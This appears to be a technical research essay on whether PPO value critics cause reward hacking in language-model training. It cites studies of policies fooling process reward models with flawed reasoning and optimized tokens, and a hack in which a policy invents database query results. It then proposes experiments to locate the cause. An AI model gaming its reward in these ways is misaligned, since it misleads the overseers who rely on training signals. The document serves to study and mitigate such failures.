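Using a value-like score as the reward can fail even when the scores aren't summed across steps. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used two process reward models as the only reward in GRPO training on AIME contest problems. One of them, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, which is what a critic predicts when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only its estimate at the last step. The policies reached scores above 0.9, while their accuracy stayed below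 4 percent. Policies trained with the Skywork model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would inflate these models' scores. Adding 100 optimized tokens to flawed solutions raised the average score that the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model gave them from 0.24 to 0.95. The 7-billion-parameter version was much harder to exploit, and its score peaked at 0.35.

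So a network that predicts success can be very easy to fool. If the same network were used as a critic with lambda set to one, PPO would subtract its score of 0.95 from a real reward of zero, and the policy would gain nothing from the inflated score. Ordinary PPO would also keep retraining the network on the policy's new failures.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do retrain their process reward model. Their method, PRIME, gives each token the reward

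$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. PRIME trains the scoring model $\pi_\phi$ in every round to predict whether whole responses are correct, so it needs no labels for individual steps.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes these token rewards as increments of an estimated Q-value, so adding them up doesn't count the same score many times, unlike in the PURE experiments. But the final estimate remains in the sum, and any error in it becomes part of the return. PRIME's formula also subtracts an average from every token's reward, so the total deduction grows with the length of the response, like the per-step penalty above.

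PRIME nevertheless trained well. Average accuracy on seven maths and coding benchmarks rose from 28.8 to 43.9 percent over 592 steps. At step 240 it was 41.0 percent, compared with 36.9 percent when training used only outcome rewards. Cui and colleagues credit the regular updates of the scoring model with preventing reward hacking. That is plausible, but PRIME also adds an exact outcome reward on every problem. In the PURE experiments, far fewer exact rewards were enough to stabilize training.

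### Cases where researchers blame the critic

No published case seems to show a language model hacking its reward because the critic overrated some kind of text. The paper on querying a knowledge graph explicitly claims this happened, but it doesn't state lambda, and its PPO run also changed other settings.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, researchers trained Gemma2-2B using PPO with a lambda of 0.95 and a critic initialized from the reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the responses got worse. After one epoch, a judge gave the responses a length-corrected win rate of only 0.1 percent against the starting model's. When the researchers subtracted a reference response's score from each score and passed the result through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, the win rate was 70.8 percent and the critic's loss was more stable. The sigmoid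 helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and the researchers took this as support for their view that critic stability is an important source of the benefit.

But the sigmoid also reduces how much the policy gains from hacking. Moving a response's score from 5 to 10 points above the reference adds less than 0.01 to the reward. GRPO already rescales rewards within each group, which may leave the sigmoid less to fix regardless of whether there is a critic. The researchers also tried standardizing the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. This should keep the critic's targets from getting very large, but the win rate was still only 0.03 percent.

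The hacked responses were more than twice as long as the starting model's. In the VC-PPO experiments, initializing the critic from a reward model pushed the policy towards short responses, so the error from that initialization doesn't explain this hack. Other critic errors could still have contributed.

After a period of reward hacking, two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, also saw their reward model scores collapse. The critic is a more plausible cause here, because unstable advantage estimates could explain a drop in the measured reward, while reward hacking alone doesn't. Even if the critic was the cause, it might only have added noise.

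General accounts of the field also treat critic errors and reward hacking as separate problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features that correlate with high rewards, shortcuts around the reasoning, the reward model or judge, and the tools and tests around the task. It doesn't list the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes misleading value estimates and reward hacking as separate limitations of PPO. This is only weak evidence that critic errors don't cause reward hacking, since hardly anyone has looked for hacks that exploit the critic.

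The suspicion may come partly from algorithms such as DDPG and its successor TD3, whose policies are known to exploit the critic. Their critic $Q_w(s,a)$ takes an action as input, and the policy $\mu_\theta$ changes its parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta Q_w(s,\mu_\theta(s))$ to raise the critic's output. This moves the policy toward actions that the critic overrates, including untried ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes how TD3 also learns from stored experience with temporal-difference updates. Its targets therefore contain the critics' own predictions and can pass on an overestimate, which TD3 limits by using the lower of two critics' predictions. PPO never follows its critic's gradient. It only makes sampled tokens more or less likely, and at lambda of one it does so based on the observed return. PPO most resembles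 these algorithms at lambda of zero, but even then the policy must sample an overrated token before PPO can reinforce it.

### How to test whether the critic caused a hack

Suppose a PPO run with a lambda of 0.95 develops a reward hack, such as inventing the results of database queries. Researchers could test whether the critic is responsible by repeating the run with less reliance on it.

Every repeat of the training should start from a checkpoint saved before the hack appeared, because a model that has already hacked could do so again even under a version of the training that would not have caused the hack. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a 2026 study of learned hacking, 80 steps of training on an accurate reward brought such a model's hacking rate down to 3 percent. When the flawed reward returned, the rate reached 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with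 164 steps for a model that started fresh.

The first repeat sets lambda to one for the policy's advantages and leaves the critic and its training unchanged. This removes only the bootstrapping from the policy's update. Truncated responses must get an actual score, or the critic's prediction could still enter the return. Because a lambda of one makes updates noisier, the policy may take longer to find the same hack. Researchers should therefore compare the runs once they reach similar measured reward, and use several seeds.

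The next repeat of the experiment removes the critic and uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Everything else, including clipping and normalization, should stay the same, because critic-free algorithms differ greatly in how readily they lead to reward hacking.

| Hack at lambda of one? | Hack without a critic? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward pays for the hack, and no critic is needed |
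| No | No | The hack depends on bootstrapping, or the repeats learned too slowly to find it |
| Yes | No | The critic matters as a baseline, through noise, clipping or a coding error |
| No | Yes | The reward pays for the hack, and the run at lambda of one probably missed it by chance |

Only the second row implicates the critic's predictions, but it doesn't show that the critic overrated the hack. To test whether it did, researchers need to compare predicted values with realized returns while the hack is spreading, at states where some responses begin to invent query results and others don't.

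If the critic overrates the invented results relative to the honest branch, and their realized return is no higher, the policy is exploiting the critic. The reward is at fault if the invented results earn more and the critic predicts this correctly, or if the critic underrates them and they spread anyway. If neither the returns nor the predictions are higher for the invented results, the policy may have settled on them by chance, and other seeds should produce different behaviours.

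To blame the critic, the comparison has to show that it favours the behaviour that is becoming more frequent over the alternatives. Finding just any critic error isn't enough, because such errors are common. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics' predictions stay comparatively flat across a response while values estimated from repeated continuations change sharply.

It also requires many samples. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 32 continuations per branch, the difference between two branches has a standard error of up to 0.125, so a true gap of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed in one pair. Averaging over 50 independent pairs reduces the standard error to below 0.02. *TPPO* (2026), which checks its critic at selected points in this way, notes that such checks can miss fluctuations between the points.

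When measurements are taken matters most if a critic helps a policy find a hack that the reward later reinforces. Suppose a critic overrates long responses, and the reward model has a flaw that only long responses can trigger. Bootstrapping first makes responses longer without raising the reward. Once some responses are long enough to trigger the flaw, the reward reinforces the hack on its own. A researcher who measured only at the end of training would find an accurate critic and a faulty reward. Seeing the critic's part would require checkpoints from before the reward began to rise.
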